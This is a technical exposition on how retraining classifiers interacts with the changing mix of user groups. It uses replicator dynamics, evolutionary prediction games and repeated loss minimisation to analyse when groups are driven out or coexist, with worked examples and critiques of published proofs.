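# Feedback between a classifier and the mix of groups it is trained on: when group proportions are stable

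## How a classifier and the population it learns from change each other

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, for example by turning a stretch of sound into a word or marking an email as spam. Developers train it on labelled examples, which for many products come from existing users. Users who get good results tend to stay, and some bring friends, while those who get bad results gradually leave. Each version of the classifier therefore influences who supplies the training data for the next.

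This feedback matters most when users fall into groups and the classifier works better for some groups than for others. The *group mix*, each group's share of the population that supplies the training data, then changes from round to round. The *decision boundary*, the line or surface where the classifier switches from one label to another, moves with it. Researchers have used tools from evolutionary biology to work out where this process ends. In some models one group takes over entirely, while in others several groups persist, and occasionally each gets better predictions because the others are there.

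### The feedback loop

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) introduces the problem using the example of a speech recogniser. Suppose most of its users speak with accent A and a minority with accent B. The developer chooses the model with the lowest average error over all current data, which is called *average-loss training* (or empirical risk minimisation). Most recordings come from A speakers, so a small gain on A can outweigh a large loss on B, and the recogniser makes more mistakes on B. Some B speakers stop using it and no longer contribute recordings. When the developer *retrains* the classifier, fitting it again on data from the current population, accent B has even less weight in the average than before.

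*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) also models how the people already on a platform influence who joins next. Its simulation starts with 1,000 users, 495 in the first group and 505 in the second. Members of the second group have a 50% chance of receiving a recommendation, compared with 40% for the first. The population drifts towards the second group and settles at a lopsided mix.

The feedback can also work against a group's growth. More data from a group usually helps that group, but it may help the other group more, and the first group's share then falls. We need some notation to say whether feedback reinforces growth or reverses it.

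### A population as a mixture of groups

Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, treat the loop as natural selection among $K$ groups of users. Group $k$ has its own distribution $D_k$ over pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its correct label. For accent B, these are the sounds that B speakers make and the words they meant. The distribution stays fixed. Only the group's share $p_k$ changes, and the shares sum to one. An example drawn from the whole population then follows the mixture

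$$D_p = \sum_k p_k D_k .$$

Fixing $D_k$ is a strong simplification. It rules out B speakers who adapt their pronunciation to the machine and puts each user in exactly one group. Saig and Rosenfeld list both among the limitations of their model.

The accuracy of a classifier $h$ on group $k$, written $\mathrm{acc}_k(h)$, is the probability that $h$ correctly labels an example from $D_k$. Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by the groups' shares. With 70% A speakers at 95% accuracy and 30% B speakers at 80%, overall accuracy is 90.5%. If B speakers then leave until they make up only 10% of users, overall accuracy rises to 93.5%, although the classifier is unchanged and works no better for anyone. An operator who watches only overall accuracy would think the classifier had improved.

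A group's *fitness* determines whether its share grows. Here, fitness is the expected accuracy the group gets from a classifier trained on the current mix, averaged over the randomness in training. Each group's fitness depends on the other's share because both supply data to the same classifier, even if A speakers and B speakers never meet.

Writing fitness as a function of the current mix assumes that the classifier keeps up with the population. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption explicit in a two-group model of a recommender system. The recommender updates with every interaction, whereas users tolerate some bad recommendations and change their habits slowly. In the limit where users change infinitely slowly relative to the recommender, one can replace the recommender with the model that best fits the current population and track only the users.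 If users left faster than the developer retrained, accuracy would also depend on past mixes, and the simple pictures below would not be enough.

This feedback is a special case of *performative prediction*, a framework for models whose deployment changes the data they are later applied to. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set it out in *Performative Prediction* (2020), and Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, cites the work of Hashimoto and colleagues as an example. The general framework lets deployment change the data in almost any way. Here only the group shares change, so we can track $K-1$ numbers instead of a whole distribution.

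### From invitations to the replicator equation

Saig and Rosenfeld derive the motion of the shares from a simple story about users. Each user interacts with the system $\lambda$ times per time step on average. After an accurate prediction, the user invites a peer from the same group with probability $\alpha$. Whatever the prediction, the user may also leave, with probability $\beta$ per interaction. If group $k$ has $N_k$ users at time $t$, its expected size one step later is

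$$N_k^{t+1} = \bigl(1 + \lambda(\alpha\,\mathrm{acc}_k(h) - \beta)\bigr)\,N_k^{t} .$$

As the time step shrinks, this becomes a continuous growth law, $\dot N_k = F_k N_k$, with $F_k = \lambda(\alpha\,\mathrm{acc}_k(h) - \beta)$. The dot stands for the rate of change over time, and $F_k$ is the group's fitness, a rescaled version of its accuracy. The share of the group is $p_k = N_k/N$, where $N$ is the total number of users. The quotient rule gives

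$$\dot p_k = \frac{N_k}{N}\left(\frac{\dot N_k}{N_k} - \frac{\dot N}{N}\right) = p_k\Bigl(F_k - \sum_j p_j F_j\Bigr).$$

This is the *replicator equation*, in which a group's share grows in proportion to its size and to how far its fitness exceeds the average. *Replicator Dynamics*, a textbook chapter, credits Taylor and Jonker with first presenting it formally in 1978.

Putting the expression for $F_k$ back in makes the leaving rate cancel:

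$$\dot p_k = \lambda\alpha\,p_k\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_k(h) - \text{overall accuracy}\bigr).$$

Suppose every user makes one request a day, an accurate answer leads to an invitation 10% of the time, and 8.5% of requests end with the user leaving. At 95% accuracy, the number of A speakers grows by 1% a day; at 80%, the number of B speakers shrinks by 0.5%. Starting from 700 A speakers and 300 B speakers, B's share falls from 30% to about 29.7% in a day. If the leaving probability rises to 12%, the groups shrink by 2.5% and 4%, and B's share again falls to about 29.7%. The equation tracks only shares, so the mix can be stable while the platform loses its users. Shashidhar and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each group its own arrival rate, so that both groups can stay at full participation or one can drop out.

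Besides invitations, Saig and Rosenfeld derive the equation from content creators who copy more profitable creators and, as a limiting case, from a firm that shifts its advertising budget towards campaigns with better returns. Their main results do not require the exact equation, only continuity, a condition on where the motion may stop, and a positive correlation between the movement of the shares and fitness. For two groups, this means that the better-served group grows, so all the processes they allow move the mix in the same direction and differ only in speed. The derivation does not establish whether real users behave this way, which is an empirical question.

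### Where the mix can come to rest

An *equilibrium* is a group mix that retraining and users' responses leave unchanged. Under the replicator equation, this requires every group with a nonzero share to receive the average accuracy, so all surviving groups get the same accuracy. Saig and Rosenfeld note that this satisfies a standard fairness criterion, overall accuracy equality, but that a system may look fair today because it drove some groups out in the past.

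An equilibrium is *stable* if the mix returns to it after a small disturbance, such as a promotion that brings in a few hundred extra B speakers. It is *unstable* if the disturbance grows, and *neutral* if the disturbance neither grows nor shrinks. *Exclusion* means that one group's share goes to 1 and the others' shares go to 0. *Coexistence* is an equilibrium in which at least two groups keep a positive share.

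Coexistence is *mutualistic* if every group gets higher accuracy than it would if the developer trained the classifier on that group alone, and *competitive* if every group gets lower accuracy. Some mixes are neither. Coexisting groups receive equal accuracy, so a group that would get 95% alone and a group that would get 80% alone might both get 90% together, which is worse for the first and better for the second.

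A population with a single group is always an equilibrium of the replicator equation, because a group with no members has nobody to send invitations and so cannot grow. Saig and Rosenfeld use "equilibrium" more narrowly, for mixes at which no absent group would get higher accuracy than the groups present (in game theory, a Nash equilibrium). The rest points this excludes are all unstable, so the choice of definition doesn't affect which mixes can last.

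### Reading a plot of two accuracies

With two groups, A's share determines B's, so a single plot can show the whole model. The horizontal axis runs from a population of only B speakers on the left to only A speakers on the right. One curve shows the classifier's accuracy on A speakers when it is trained at each mix, and the other shows its accuracy on B speakers. An experimenter can draw both curves without data on who leaves, by training a classifier at each of several mixes and testing it on the two groups separately.

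A's share grows wherever its accuracy curve lies above B's and shrinks wherever it lies below. Where the curves cross, the groups receive equal accuracy and the mix stays constant. A crossing is stable if a group that grows slightly then gets lower accuracy than the other, because its share shrinks back. If it gets higher accuracy instead, it keeps growing and the mix moves further from the crossing. A's share increases from left to right on the plot, so at a stable crossing A's curve passes from above B's to below it in that direction.

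The stability of a crossing depends on how the gap between the curves changes as A grows. The crossing can be stable even if A's accuracy rises, provided that B's accuracy rises faster. An *oracle learner* is an idealised learner that always finds the most accurate classifier in its class for the current mix. When the groups have different best classifiers, all its crossings are unstable.

*Replicator Dynamics* gives an example of a stable crossing with animals in place of users. If $x$ is the share of animals that share food, a sharer's average payoff is $1 + x$ and an aggressive animal's is $3x$. The two payoffs are equal at $x = 1/2$. Sharers do better and spread when $x$ is below 1/2, and aggressive animals do when it is above, so the share moves toward 1/2 from either side. In a numerical simulation, ten steps take it from 0.6 to 0.561 and from 0.4 to 0.439.

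When the curves cross at most once, the two edges of the plot settle the outcome:

| Higher accuracy when A is rare | Higher accuracy when B is rare | Crossing | Where the mix goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | none | all A |
| B | B | none | all B |
| A | B | stable | to the crossing |
| B | A | unstable | all A or all B, depending on the start |
| equal at every mix | equal at every mix | curves coincide | stays where it is |

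*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) lists these cases for two types under the replicator equation: dominance (the first two rows), coexistence, bistability and neutrality. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) extends the rule to games with more than two players, using sign changes in a sequence of payoff differences in place of crossings. Neutrality arises whenever two groups supply statistically identical data, because no classifier can then favour one over the other and only chance shifts their shares.

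The same plot shows whether coexistence is mutualistic or competitive. The height of A's curve at the right edge is A's accuracy when A is the only group, and the height of B's curve at the left edge is the same for B. Coexistence is mutualistic if the curves cross above both of these heights and competitive if they cross below both. Stability depends on how the curves cross, while mutualism depends on the height of the crossing, so neither guarantees the other.

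### The invasion test

The edges of the plot are often enough to show that a stable mix exists. At the right edge, the classifier is trained on a population made up almost entirely of A. If it is more accurate for the few B users than for the A majority, B can grow from rarity, or "invade". The left edge provides the same test with the groups swapped. If each group can invade the other, A's curve is higher at the left edge and B's is higher at the right, so there is at least one stable crossing in between, as long as neither curve jumps.

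Ecologists have long used this test on competing species. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* defines the invasion growth rate as a species' average growth per individual while it is rare and the rest of the community is at steady state. *Permanence via invasion graphs* gives the two-species rule, called *mutual invasibility*, that competitors coexist if each has a positive invasion growth rate against the other. *Plant-soil feedbacks promote coexistence and resilience in multi-species communities* gives the condition that each species harms itself more than it harms its competitor. The counterpart for a classifier is that each group's data improves that group's accuracy less than it improves the other group's.

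A classifier trained on one group's data can be more accurate on another group that barely appears in the data. Saig and Rosenfeld construct a case with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. Two mirror-image groups, A and B, each draw 80% of their examples from one class, where a fifth of the labels are wrong, and 20% from the other class, where the labels are clean. A's noisy class is B's clean one. A classifier trained on A alone memorises A's wrong labels and is 74.4% accurate on A. It is 80% accurate on B, because it has learned from clean labels for most of B's examples. So B can invade A and, by symmetry, A can invade B. The mix settles at half and half, where accuracy is 73.1% on both groups. This coexistence is stable but competitive, since each group gets lower accuracy than it would alone.

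The test is sufficient for a stable crossing but not necessary. Saig and Rosenfeld also train a support vector machine, a standard method that here fits a single threshold, on two groups. They use three strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted weights small. At the strongest setting there are five equilibria. Both single-group populations are stable, so neither group can invade the other, but an even split is also stable. The other two equilibria, near 20% and 80%, are unstable. A group that starts with 10% of the users therefore dies out, but if it starts with 30% it grows to half.

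## Proofs that retraining for accuracy leaves one group

The nearest-neighbour and support vector machine examples both rely on imperfect learners. Nearest neighbour memorises wrong labels, and the support vector machine is somewhat less accurate because it keeps its weights small. Saig and Rosenfeld also study the case without these imperfections, where the developer always deploys the most accurate classifier available for the current mix. They prove that no mix of groups with different best classifiers can then be stable. The proof is short, but it needs a slightly stronger condition than they state.

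Their result is about *evolutionary prediction games*. A learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ and the group distributions $D_1, \dots, D_K$ together determine the expected accuracy of every group at every mix $p$:

$$F_k(p) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mathcal{A}(p)}\bigl[\mathrm{acc}_k(h)\bigr].$$

$\mathcal{A}(p)$ stands for training on data from mix $p$. The game is the list of functions $(F_1, \dots, F_K)$, which for two groups is the pair of accuracy curves on the plot. The word "game" comes from evolutionary game theory, where a type's payoff depends on how common each type is. Users don't have to plan or know that they are competing.

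### A classifier trained once

If the developer trains a classifier on the initial population and never updates it, each group's accuracy stays constant, so both curves are horizontal lines. The group with the highest accuracy grows whatever the current mix, and eventually takes over. If several groups tie for the highest accuracy, they keep their relative sizes and the rest disappear.

In the earlier speech example, B's share would fall from 30% to 1% in about 250 days. If the gap in accuracy were only a tenth of a percentage point, the same decline would take about a century. Saig and Rosenfeld caution that their extinction results describe only the limit, not how long it takes to reach it.

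Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, illustrates the same process with a hypothetical savings bank. One depositor earns 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, drawn from each depositor in proportion to their savings. The depositor with the higher rate eventually has all the money. Any difference in rates produces this outcome, although a smaller difference takes longer.

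### Why an oracle learner cannot hold a mix in place

Saig and Rosenfeld's main theorem shows that adapting the classifier through retraining doesn't help the smaller group if the learner is an oracle. They assume that the groups' accuracies change continuously with the mix and that each group has a different best classifier. Under these assumptions, they prove that overall accuracy never falls, that a stable equilibrium always exists, and that every stable equilibrium contains a single group.

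For two groups, A and B, the proof needs only some facts about straight lines. Let $p$ be A's share, and consider any fixed classifier with accuracy $a$ on A and $b$ on B. Its overall accuracy, $pa + (1-p)b$, is a straight line in $p$ with slope $a - b$, going from $b$ at $p = 0$ to $a$ at $p = 1$.

Every available classifier has such a line, and the oracle learner chooses the highest one at each mix. The best achievable accuracy is therefore

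$$V(p) = \max_h \bigl[\,p\,\mathrm{acc}_A(h) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{acc}_B(h)\,\bigr].$$

A maximum of straight lines is *convex*, meaning it can bend upwards but never downwards. The classifier that is best halfway between two mixes has an accuracy there equal to the average of its accuracies at the two mixes, because its accuracy follows a straight line. $V$ is at least as high as that line at both mixes, so its value halfway between them is at most the average of its values at the two.

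The slope of $V$ tells us which group is growing. At mix $p$, the line of the chosen classifier $h_p$ touches $V$, and it lies on or below $V$ everywhere else. Where $V$ is smooth, this line must be its tangent, so

$$V'(p) = \mathrm{acc}_A(h_p) - \mathrm{acc}_B(h_p).$$

A small change in the mix may also change the best classifier, but replacing $h_p$ with a slightly different classifier has no first-order effect on overall accuracy, because $h_p$ was already the best choice at $p$.

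With this slope, the replicator equation becomes $\dot p = \lambda\alpha\,p(1-p)\,V'(p)$, and overall accuracy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = V'(p)\,\dot p = \lambda\alpha\,p(1-p)\,V'(p)^2 \ge 0 .$$

A's share rises where $V$ slopes up and falls where it slopes down, so the population always moves toward higher $V$. A convex curve can't have an isolated peak between its two ends, so the population ends up with a single group unless it reaches a flat stretch. If $V$ has a lowest point between the ends, its slope there is zero and the groups receive equal accuracy. The mix can stay at that point, but a small disturbance in either direction makes it move further away. The groups can therefore coexist only at the mix where the best achievable accuracy is lowest.

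Saig and Rosenfeld illustrate this with two groups of points in the plane, A and B, and the best straight boundary between two classes. When A makes up 70% of the population, the boundary is about 97% accurate on A and 78% on B. The even mix is an unstable equilibrium, and whichever group starts larger takes over.

For two groups, convexity also means that the gap in A's favour never narrows as A grows. The group that the first oracle classifier serves better is therefore the one that remains, whether or not the developer retrains. That group may be the harder one to classify. Suppose one available boundary is 95% accurate on A and 60% on B, and the other is 65% accurate on A and 90% on B. If A starts with 45% of users, the learner chooses the second boundary and A disappears. The platform ends up with 90% accuracy, although it could have reached 95% with A alone.

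The same argument works beyond the replicator equation. In *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, Sandholm (2000) studies games with a *potential*, a function whose slopes are the payoffs, and proves that populations climb the potential whenever growth is positively correlated with payoff. This also rules out endless cycles. Every continuous game between two types has a potential, so with two groups every learner has one. The oracle learner is special because its potential is convex.

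### Two points and their mean

Hashimoto and colleagues use an example that can be solved by hand. Every user in group A has the value $+1$ and every user in group B has the value $-1$. The model predicts one number for everyone, the mean of the current data, because this minimises the average squared error. In their version, new users arrive at a constant rate. Here the population is closed, so groups grow only through their existing members.

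If A's share is $p$, the mean is $2p - 1$. The two groups' losses are

$$L_A = (1 - (2p-1))^2 = 4(1-p)^2, \qquad L_B = (-1 - (2p-1))^2 = 4p^2,$$

and the average loss is $p L_A + (1-p) L_B = 4p(1-p)$. The average is highest at the even mix:

| A's share | A's loss | B's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0 | 4, for any B user who returned | 0 |

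Taking fitness to be the negative of the loss, and measuring time so that the constant in front is 1, the replicator equation gives

$$\dot p = p(1-p)(L_B - L_A) = 4p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This is zero at $p = 1/2$, positive above it and negative below it. Near the even mix, a deviation $\varepsilon$ grows at the rate $2\varepsilon$. If A starts at 51%, it reaches 99% after 2.75 units of time. With the model fixed at its initial prediction of 0.02, the same change would take 57 units. Retraining doesn't change which group takes over, but here it makes the takeover about twenty times faster.

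The average loss keeps falling even as B's loss quadruples. The convexity argument applies to squared error as well as accuracy, but only if the learner minimises the same loss that makes users stay or leave. If it 
minimises a surrogate such as the hinge loss while users respond to wrong labels, the argument no longer holds and the groups can coexist stably.

### Three groups and the appearance of fairness

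With more groups, $V$ is a convex surface over all possible mixes, and under the replicator equation it rises at the rate

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \lambda\alpha \sum_k p_k \bigl(\mathrm{acc}_k(h_p) - V(p)\bigr)^2 .$$

The sum is the variance of accuracy between groups, weighted by their shares. The climb stops only when the classifier is equally accurate on every group still present. Saig and Rosenfeld plot a three-group example with an oracle linear classifier and find seven equilibria. The three single-group populations are stable, and the four mixed populations, one for each pair of groups and one for all three together, are unstable.

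The mean example has the same pattern if we place the three groups at the points $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The mean is then simply $(p_1, p_2, p_3)$, and group $k$ has the loss

$$L_k = 1 - 2p_k + \sum_j p_j^2 .$$

The sum is the same for every group, so larger groups always get lower losses. Suppose the shares start at 40%, 40% and 20%. The first two groups have a loss of 0.56 and the third has a loss of 0.96. The third group shrinks, and the mix approaches an even split between the other two. At that split, the two remaining groups each have a loss of 0.5, while someone from the third group who tried the system would have a loss of 1.5.

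An auditor who compared the remaining groups would find perfect equality, as at any equilibrium of the replicator equation. With only one group left, the criterion holds trivially. To discover that other groups had left, the auditor would need records of the earlier mix or test data from people who no longer use the product. The two-group equilibrium is also temporary, since a slight imbalance between the two groups would eventually drive out one of them too.

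Imposing a fairness criterion at each round of training doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2019) analyse a model in which users arrive and depart, and some groups vanish from the data even when decisions satisfy commonly used fairness criteria. They argue that the choice of criterion has to account for how users respond to decisions.

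### When a compromise is best over a range of mixes

The proof that coexistence is unstable requires that $V$ has no flat stretch. Saig and Rosenfeld try to guarantee this by assuming that the groups have different best classifiers, but this is not enough. Suppose a developer has only three boundaries to choose from:

| Boundary | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Overall accuracy when A's share is $p$ | Best when |
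|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours A | 0.95 | 0.70 | $0.70 + 0.25p$ | $p \ge 0.6$ |
| Compromise | 0.85 | 0.85 | $0.85$ | $0.4 \le p \le 0.6$ |
| Favours B | 0.70 | 0.95 | $0.95 - 0.25p$ | $p \le 0.4$ |

When A's share is between 40% and 60%, the learner chooses the compromise and both groups get 85% accuracy, so neither share changes. These equilibria are neutral, so if a promotion moves A's share from 50% to 55%, it stays at 55%. Just above 60%, the learner switches to the boundary that favours A, and A takes over. The neutral range exists because the compromise is more accurate at an even mix than either of the other boundaries, which would reach 82.5%. A compromise with 80% accuracy on both groups would never be the best choice.

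The groups in this example have different best classifiers, as the theorem requires. But their accuracies jump at 40% and 60%, which violates the continuity assumption. With any finite set of boundaries, such a jump occurs whenever the learner switches to one with different group accuracies. The flat stretch might therefore be a side effect of the jumps.

It isn't, because a continuous range of boundaries can remove the jumps while keeping the flat stretch. For example, suppose the best achievable accuracy is still 0.85 between 40% and 60%, rises as $0.85 + 0.25(p - 0.6)^2$ above 60%, and mirrors this curve below 40%. A boundary trained on A alone is then 89% accurate on A and 69% on B, and one trained on B alone has the reverse accuracies. The group accuracies now change continuously and the best classifiers differ, yet every mix between 40% and 60% is still a neutral equilibrium.

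Saig and Rosenfeld state in their proof sketch that different best classifiers make $V$ strictly convex, meaning it has no straight stretches. But the argument in their appendix shows only that $V$ can't be constant all the way from one single-group population to the other. Strict convexity doesn't follow, because $V$ could still have a flat stretch in the middle.

How much of the theorem holds depends on what "stable" means. Saig and Rosenfeld call an equilibrium stable if it attracts nearby mixes. No single mix in the flat stretch does this, so it is still true that only single-group populations are stable in this sense. But the claim that all other equilibria are unstable is false. Sandholm distinguishes *Lyapunov stability*, where a small disturbance can't lead the population far away, from *asymptotic stability*, where the population also returns. Mixes inside the flat stretch are Lyapunov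 stable but not asymptotically stable. For two groups, the theorem would hold if it also required their accuracies to be equal at no more than one mix.

A neutral range offers limited protection in practice. The mix has no tendency to return to the centre of the range, so random changes in who joins and leaves can eventually carry it past an edge.

Saig and Rosenfeld allow an exception for groups that share a best classifier and get the same accuracy from it. These groups can coexist in any proportion because training on any of them favors the same boundary. In one example, groups A and B have identical data and group C has different data. Depending on the starting mix, either C takes over or A and B take over together.

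### Groups that demand different levels of accuracy

So far, all groups have responded to accuracy in the same way. But B speakers may have a good alternative product and leave sooner than A speakers who get equally bad results. A *retention function* models this by mapping a group's error to the fraction of its users who stay. Saig and Rosenfeld use a looser version, in which each group has its own increasing function $\nu_k$ from accuracy to fitness. A simple case is $\nu_k(x) = x - b_k$, where a group with a larger $b_k$ needs higher accuracy to reach the same fitness.

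With two groups, the oracle learner still has no stable mix for any pair of continuous, strictly increasing retention functions, again provided that fitness is equal at no more than one mix. This is because A's accuracy never falls as A's share rises. If the learner accepted worse results for A in return for better ones for B after A had grown, the same trade would have been even more attractive earlier, when B had more weight, so the learner would already have made it. By the same reasoning, B's accuracy never rises as A grows. Since the retention functions are increasing, A's retention never falls and B's never rises, so A's advantage can only change from negative to positive.

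For more than two groups, the proof covers only functions of the form $ax - b_k$, where the slope $a$ is positive and the same for every group. The potential is then $aV(p) - \sum_k b_k p_k$, which is still convex.

Which group survives can change when the groups have different retention functions. In the two-point example, suppose A's fitness is lower by a constant 0.8 because its users have a better alternative. The unstable equilibrium moves from 50% to 60%. If A starts with 55% of users, it dies out even though its loss is 0.81 and B's is 1.21. At the equilibrium, the groups have equal fitness but different losses, 0.64 for A and 1.44 for B, so equal accuracy at equilibrium depends on the groups having the same retention function.

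Saig and Rosenfeld also claim that average fitness always rises for two groups with increasing retention functions. Their proof has a sign error, and the claim is false in general. Suppose each unit of loss reduces B's fitness by two units and A's by one. When A's share is 45%, A's fitness is −1.21 and B's is −1.62, so A's share grows. When it reaches 55%, average fitness has fallen from −1.44 to −1.53. Classifiers with error rates equal to one eighth of these losses would produce the same decline.

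The population still climbs a potential, but this potential is no longer average fitness. Sandholm describes a similar situation in traffic, where drivers who switch to quicker routes climb a potential that typically differs from the total payoff of all drivers, so switching does not necessarily improve traffic overall. The claim about average fitness does hold when the retention functions have the same slope.

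### Competitive exclusion as an analogy

Saig and Rosenfeld compare their theorem to the *competitive exclusion principle* in ecology, which Hardin sums up as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." If two species that don't interbreed fill the same ecological role in the same place, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the other eventually dies out. Hardin describes experiments in which Thomas Park and collaborators kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some conditions which one died out varied. Chance disturbances near an unstable equilibrium would produce this pattern, although Hardin leaves the explanation open.

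The analogy is misleading about which groups can coexist. In Hardin's account, similar species exclude each other and can coexist only if they differ ecologically. With an oracle learner, groups that need different boundaries push each other out, while groups with identical data can coexist. This is because users compete over the position of the boundary, rather than consuming accuracy as beetles consume flour, and groups that need the same boundary have nothing to compete over. The savings bank example does fit groups that share a best classifier but get slightly different accuracy from it, because retraining then leaves the classifier unchanged and the small difference compounds.

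The two results also differ in how easily they can be tested. Hardin argues that observations can't prove or disprove the exclusion principle taken by itself, because ecologists who find two similar species coexisting will look for a difference they had missed. *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a reply in *Science*, objected that the principle as usually formulated had little justification and could lead people to neglect important evidence. The theorem about oracle learners is easier to check against a particular system, because a researcher can measure the accuracy curves directly. If they cross in the stable direction by more than measurement error, the learner is not choosing the most accurate classifier at every mix.

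## Models with a steady flow of new users

In the models so far, a group grows only through its existing members, so a group that disappears can never return. Most products also gain users in other ways. For example, people may see an advertisement for a speech recogniser, or buy a phone with one already installed, and try it before they know how well it handles their accent. These newcomers keep every group in the training data. Whether they also keep the group proportions stable depends on how long users stay and on whether bad service also deters newcomers.

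### Retained users plus newcomers

The retention model comes from Hashimoto and colleagues. Let $N_k^t$ be the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, and let $L_k$ be their average loss. The developer retrains once per round, and the next round's users are those who stayed plus a constant number of newcomers $n_k$:

$$N_k^{t+1} = \nu(L_k)\,N_k^t + n_k .$$

The retention function $\nu$ gives the fraction of users who stay each round, and it falls as the loss rises. If group $k$ had a constant loss $L_k$ and gained $n_k$ new users each round, its size would settle at $n_k / (1 - \nu(L_k))$, where departures equal arrivals. With 1,000 new users a round, a group that keeps 90% of its users settles at 10,000, and one that keeps 50% settles at 2,000.

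Their first example has two clusters of points. Each cluster gains 1,000 new users a round, and users stay with a probability equal to the classifier's accuracy on their cluster. One boundary works well for both clusters, but the best boundary for either cluster alone gets only half of the other's labels right. The first classifier is about equally accurate on both clusters. Then, by chance, the right-hand cluster ends up with slightly fewer examples, training tilts the boundary in favour of the left-hand one, and more users on the right leave. After 500 rounds, the training data contain almost no examples from the right-hand cluster. In ten repetitions with logistic regression, accuracy on the shrinking group usually fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

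"Almost none" refers to the right-hand cluster's share of the data, which shrinks because the left-hand cluster keeps growing. The right-hand cluster can never have fewer than the 1,000 users who have just arrived, and at 50% accuracy it would still have about 2,000. At 99.5% accuracy, the left-hand cluster would grow toward 200,000 users, and the right-hand cluster would then make up about 1% of the data.

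### When an even mix is unstable

To test whether an equilibrium is stable, Hashimoto and colleagues calculate what one round does to a small disturbance. When $K$ groups have equal headcounts and equal losses, their result amounts to a multiplier for the imbalance:

$$\text{multiplier} = \nu + \frac{s\,\rho}{K}.$$

Here $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay at the equilibrium, $s$ is their sensitivity (how much retention falls per unit of extra loss), and $\rho$ measures how much helping one group hurts another. The even mix is unstable if the multiplier is above 1. The term $\nu$ accounts for the old imbalance that staying users carry into the next round, and the other term accounts for the new imbalance that retraining creates.

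$\rho$ is the largest eigenvalue of $G H^{-1} G^\top$, where each row of $G$ is the gradient of one group's loss with respect to the model's parameters and $H$ is the curvature (Hessian) of the average loss. With two groups and a single parameter, the two losses slope in opposite directions with the same steepness $g$ at the value that minimizes the average loss, and $\rho = 2g^2/H$. So $\rho$ is larger when the slopes are steep, because a small move of the parameter then helps one group a lot and harms the other, and smaller when the curvature is high, because the parameter then hardly moves when the mix changes. If the same parameter value is best for both groups, $g = 0$, so any imbalance between them dies out as newcomers replace those who leave.

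The condition for instability can also be written as

$$\frac{s}{1-\nu}\cdot\frac{\rho}{K} > 1 .$$

The first fraction is the proportional increase in a group's eventual headcount, $n_k/(1-\nu)$, per unit reduction in its loss. So an even mix is unstable when headcounts respond strongly to error and errors respond strongly to the mix.

For unequal groups, Hashimoto and colleagues give a longer condition, but one of its matrices has its rows and columns swapped. When this is corrected, the term containing that matrix vanishes, because the groups' gradients, weighted by their shares, cancel at the trained model. Under the corrected condition, the equilibrium is unstable if $\mathrm{diag}(\nu_k) + \mathrm{diag}(p_k s_k)\,G H^{-1} G^\top$ has an eigenvalue above 1, where $p_k$ is group $k$'s share. The error doesn't affect the result for equal groups.

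### The two-point example with newcomers

The earlier example with users at $+1$ and $-1$ shows how much difference newcomers can make. The model again predicts the mean of the current data, but now $n$ newcomers join each group every round and a fraction $e^{-c \times \text{loss}}$ of existing users stays, where $c$ sets how strongly users react to errors. At the even mix, the model predicts 0, so both groups have a loss of 1 and a fraction $e^{-c}$ of their existing users stays.

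Suppose A's headcount is above its equilibrium value $N^*$ by a small proportion $\varepsilon$, and B's is below it by the same proportion. The mean moves to $\varepsilon$, so A's loss falls to about $1 - 2\varepsilon$ and B's rises to about $1 + 2\varepsilon$. The number of A users who stay is

$$N^*(1+\varepsilon)\,e^{-c(1-2\varepsilon)} \approx N^* e^{-c}\bigl(1 + (1+2c)\,\varepsilon\bigr).$$

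Both groups gain the same number of newcomers, who add no imbalance of their own. After one round, the imbalance is therefore $e^{-c}(1+2c)\,\varepsilon$.

This multiplier combines two effects. The imbalance among existing users grows by a factor of $1 + 2c$, as it would in a closed population. But existing users make up only a fraction $e^{-c}$ of the next round, so newcomers dilute that imbalance.

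| $c$ | Users who stay at the even mix | Multiplier without newcomers | Multiplier with newcomers | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.20 | 1.09 | unstable |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2.00 | 1.21 | unstable |
| 1 | 37% | 3.00 | 1.10 | unstable |
| 1.26 | 28% | 3.51 | 1.00 | borderline |
| 2 | 14% | 5.00 | 0.68 | stable |

At $c = 1$, the multiplier is $3/e$, or about 1.10, and a small imbalance doubles roughly every seven rounds. Hashimoto and colleagues reach the same verdict from their general condition, with $\rho = 4$ against a threshold of about 3.4. (They print the Hessian as 1/2, which is really its inverse.)

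The even mix becomes stable when $e^c$ exceeds $1 + 2c$, which happens above $c \approx 1.26$. Fewer than about 28% of users then stay from one round to the next, so new arrivals make up most of each training set and determine its mix. Making users less sensitive doesn't stabilize the even mix. At $c = 0.1$, errors drive few people away, but existing users stay long enough for small differences to build up.

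The stability at high turnover is only local. At $c = 2$, there is a second, unstable equilibrium where A has about 83% of the users and a headcount about five times its arrivals per round. If A starts with six times its arrivals per round and B starts with little more than one round of arrivals, A keeps growing because its users get such good predictions that few of them leave.

Stability also depends on when the developer counts the newcomers. In this model, everyone who joins appears in the next training set, however poor the predictions they receive. Suppose instead that people join throughout the round and can leave before the next retraining, at a rate proportional to their loss. If the developer trains only on those still present at the end, the multiplier becomes $2 - e^{-c}$, which is above 1 at every level of turnover. Newcomers therefore stabilise the mix here only if the developer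 keeps some of their data from before bad predictions drive them away.

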